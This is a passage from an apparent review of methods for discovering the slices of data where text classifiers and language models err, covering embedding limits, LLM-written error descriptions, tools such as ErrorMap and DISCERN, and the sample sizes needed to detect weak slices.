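*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text half of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The paper concludes that the embedding contains the negation but the similarity score fails to use it. The clustering programs used for slice discovery also compare whole embeddings, so topic, which affects many of an embedding's numbers, can easily outweigh the small shift from "not".

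In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) tested how far embeddings shift when one word, either "not" or a harmless article such as "the", is inserted at a random place in a Dutch or English sentence. A Dutch model called GroNLP separated the two kinds of insertion almost perfectly on a set of short job skills, with an overlap of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Embeddings from fastText, an older method, shifted less for "not" than for the article. GroNLP's result is encouraging, but most of the skill descriptions had fewer than ten tokens, so one extra word was a large change. Inserting words at random also produces odd sentences, and the oddness may be causing the shift.

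Who did what to whom is even harder to capture. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, a 2018 study of earlier sentence embeddings, found that they handled negation fairly well but scored only 62% to 63% on a test of who did what, modestly above chance. The same weakness explains the nurse and patient example.

The Spotlight and GEORGE searched the classifier's own last layer, which is organised around the task rather than the topic. But in that layer, a sentence whose "not" the model ignored would probably be close to sentences the model got right, just as sarcastic complaints would be close to sincere praise.

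Cao's partial remedy is to give more weight to the numbers in the embedding that differ most between a paraphrase and a negation. This improved the models' handling of negation without retraining them. However, Cao recommends it only for tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on topic. A developer who uses it to cluster errors must therefore already suspect negation, although clustering was meant to find problems without the developer having to suspect them first.

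#### Asking a person, or a language model, what the errors share

Zhang and colleagues give an example of errors that share a cause. When asked which city is further north, GPT-5 chose Montreal over London. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, and both would follow from treating cold places as northern. An embedding would place these questions near many other geography questions that the model answers correctly.

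Active Slice Discovery finds such groups by asking a person. Asking about the examples with the least certain predictions worked better than choosing examples at random or for variety. The representation of the comments also mattered. On the slice of comments that readers disagreed with, a simple classifier using the raw embeddings of Llama 3.1 reached 81.0% accuracy after 3,500 answers. With features from a sparse autoencoder, it reached 83.0% after 1,000 answers. Neither result matched the tuned neural network's 85.8%. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

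Asking a person what counts as similar avoids relying on the embedding, but the experiment used slices that people had defined beforehand. With real errors, the person can answer consistently only after forming some idea of the shared pattern.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, compared clustering with asking a language model directly. They used exam questions and school mathematics problems already tagged by subject or skill, and counted a tag as a known failure if a model got at least a third of the questions with that tag wrong. One method clustered the questions by embedding and had GPT-4o describe the clusters. Another gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers at once and asked what they had in common.

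A model then scored how well the descriptions matched the known failures. Direct prompting averaged about 3.6 over seven combinations of model and dataset, and the clustering method about 2.9. Clustering did worse even though the known failures were subjects and skills, which ought to suit embeddings. A second embedding method averaged about 3.2 over the six combinations it could handle. The score measures recall, so it doesn't penalise a method for also naming failures that don't exist.

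### A slice of text takes minutes to read

A person can look at twenty photographs and see within seconds that most of them show snow. Twenty reviews of 80 words each, a typical length in the Amazon data, take nearly seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Students in the study by Johnson and colleagues spent between two and a half and five minutes on each slice of photographs, including the time to write a description and tick the pictures that fitted it. Some still asked to see more than the 20 photographs on the screen to check their descriptions.

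Patterns in the errors are also harder to notice when each example has to be read. The word that misled a classifier may be a single "but" among 80 words, and a reader with a view about the topic can miss it. For NLI, the reader has to compare two sentences. For question answering, the reader has to compare the question, the passage and two answers.

Descriptions written by a language model were meant to spare people the work of interpreting a group from sample texts. In Menon and Srivastava's user study of DISCERN, people who read a description of a group judged new texts correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people who read sample texts. Both groups took about the same time, 177 seconds with descriptions and 185 with samples. If the 24 participants were split evenly and each judged six texts, these scores correspond to 57 and 45 correct answers out of 72. Menon and Srivastava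 don't mark the difference in accuracy as statistically significant.

To repair the classifiers, they also had a language model write new training examples that matched the descriptions. With 1,000 such examples, a DistilBERT classifier of news stories rose from 75.8% to 83.4% accuracy. Examples modelled on the sample texts alone raised it to 80.7%, so the description added nearly three points. On two other datasets, of question types and COVID tweets, it added about one point. When they instead chose real texts for people to label, picking those the classifier was least sure about usually worked better than picking those that matched a description.

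ErrorMap uses language models instead of people to read the errors. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) applied it to wrong answers from 83 language models on 35 datasets. For each wrong answer, a judging model sees the question, any reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the answer against each one, and gives the first major error a short label. A language model then merges the labels into categories over several rounds and assigns every error to a category.

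A sample of about 7,000 errors produced 17 categories, such as "computation error" and "missing required element", which covered 95.2% of the errors. To test the assignments, another model was given an error's assigned category and a random one, and it chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is easy because guessing would score 50% and the random category is often obviously wrong.

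The categories describe causes, which embeddings failed to capture. On three benchmarks meant to test difficult reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. Many were slips in arithmetic or counting, or incomplete answers. But ErrorMap analyzes only errors, so its percentages, like those from sorting by hand, can't show which kinds of question are risky. "Computation error" also describes the answer, so a developer can't tell from a new question that it belongs to that group.

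Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many classification and entity-extraction tasks because an answer that is only a label contains no explanation to analyse. The older sentiment and NLI models produced only labels. A judging model could still suggest a reason why BERT classified a review as favourable, but BERT would have given no reasoning to check it against.

### Too few errors to tell a pattern from luck

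SST-2 has 872 validation sentences. A classifier with a 6% error rate gets about 52 of them wrong. To have a good chance of showing that it does worse on some slice, a researcher needs enough sentences in that slice. The standard approximation is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the usual error rate and p₁ is the rate in the slice. The 1.645 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm in a test that looks only for worse performance, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a slice with an error rate of 12%, twice the usual rate, the top line is 0.391 + 0.273 = 0.664. Dividing by 0.06 gives 11.07, and squaring that gives about 120 sentences.

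That is 14% of the validation set. The slice would contain about 15 errors, more than a quarter of all the errors the model made. A rarer weakness of the same severity would usually go unnoticed, and testing many slices makes matters worse:

| Error rate in the slice | Sentences needed, one test | Sentences needed, 100 tests with Bonferroni's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 440 | 1,160 |
| 12% | 120 | 310 |
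| 18% | 35 | 85 |

With 100 slices to test, showing that a slice of SST-2 has an error rate of 9% would take more sentences than the dataset contains.

This obstacle comes from the datasets rather than from text. Johnson and colleagues trained their image model on 15% of the photographs and kept 75% for testing, to give the discovery programs more to search. Text researchers mostly used the validation sets that came with their benchmarks. The MNLI validation set has about 10,000 pairs, which is enough to detect a doubled error rate in a slice containing a few per cent of them.

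Better models make the shortage worse. If the usual error rate falls from 6% to 1%, detecting a slice with twice the usual rate takes about 790 sentences, almost all of SST-2's validation set. Stringham and colleagues found fewer large failure groups in a stronger model. On the school mathematics problems, five skills met their threshold for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors, while only one did for GPT-4o, covering 11.2%.

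Language models can help by writing more test examples or finding them in unlabelled data. SemSlicer could collect a thousand comments on a rare subject from a product's logs. But someone still has to decide the right label for each comment before counting the errors. If a language model does the labelling too, its mistakes can be as common as the failures under study, since a 2% error rate in a slice can't be measured with labels that are wrong 5% of the time.

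### A name that doesn't fit the group

A group of texts found by a program can mislead people, just as the photographs of giraffes next to zebras could. Suppose 200 reviews mention a battery and the classifier gets 12 of them wrong, which is its usual error rate of 6%. If the program groups ten of those 12 with five that the classifier got right, a reader will call the group "battery reviews", and the developer may needlessly collect more battery reviews for training.

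Johnson and colleagues found that 66 of the 136 descriptions they could check, including those for random errors, were wrong. They suggest that tools should look for counter-evidence, meaning examples that match a description but that the model gets right. The problem isn't limited to text, but it is harder to check for in text, because finding every photograph of a giraffe is easier than finding every disappointed review.

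SEAL did take this step, measuring accuracy on all the reviews that matched a name. That would show that "battery reviews" was a false lead, but not whether the errors had something narrower in common. If ten of the 12 reviews compared the product with an older model, for example, the failure would be real and the name too broad, but the measured error rate would still be 6%.

DISCERN tests a cluster's description before using it, but the test is too loose for small clusters. The description must match more than 80% of the texts in the cluster and less than 20% of the others. In a set of 1,000 texts with a cluster of 20, a description that matches 85% of the cluster and 19% of the other texts would pass, and it would match 17 texts inside the cluster and 186 outside it. If the classifier gets 60% of the cluster and 10% of the other texts wrong, its error rate on the matching texts is about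 14%, barely above the 11% for the whole set. The description would therefore send the developer to texts that the classifier mostly labels correctly.

SemSlicer can do the missing check because it collects every text that matches a phrase. Yang and colleagues describe automated discovery as a way to generate hypotheses and SemSlicer as a way to validate them. Combining the two would fix most of the mismatch and cost a few dollars per group.

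Users can still choose the wrong phrase. One researcher used SemSlicer to study how closely language models' judgements of social behaviour agreed with those of different groups of people. The researcher asked for texts about gender, wanting ones about unequal power between men and women, but many of the results merely contained words like "she". The next request, for "power imbalance", returned texts that the researcher mostly agreed with. It also led to a new finding that, on texts about power and age, the model agreed best with millennials and much less with people over 40. This was a single participant, but the misunderstanding came from the researcher's own choice of word, and the researcher noticed it only by reading the results.

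A name can also fit the group perfectly but have nothing to do with the errors, as "island" did in iSEA's travel texts. *UNMASK* tests for this by making small edits that remove a suspected feature from a text and checking whether the prediction changes. Removing a word or phrase is straightforward, but removing a feature like "customers who had expected worse" means rewriting the review. A language model can do the rewriting, but someone then has to check that the correct label is still the same.
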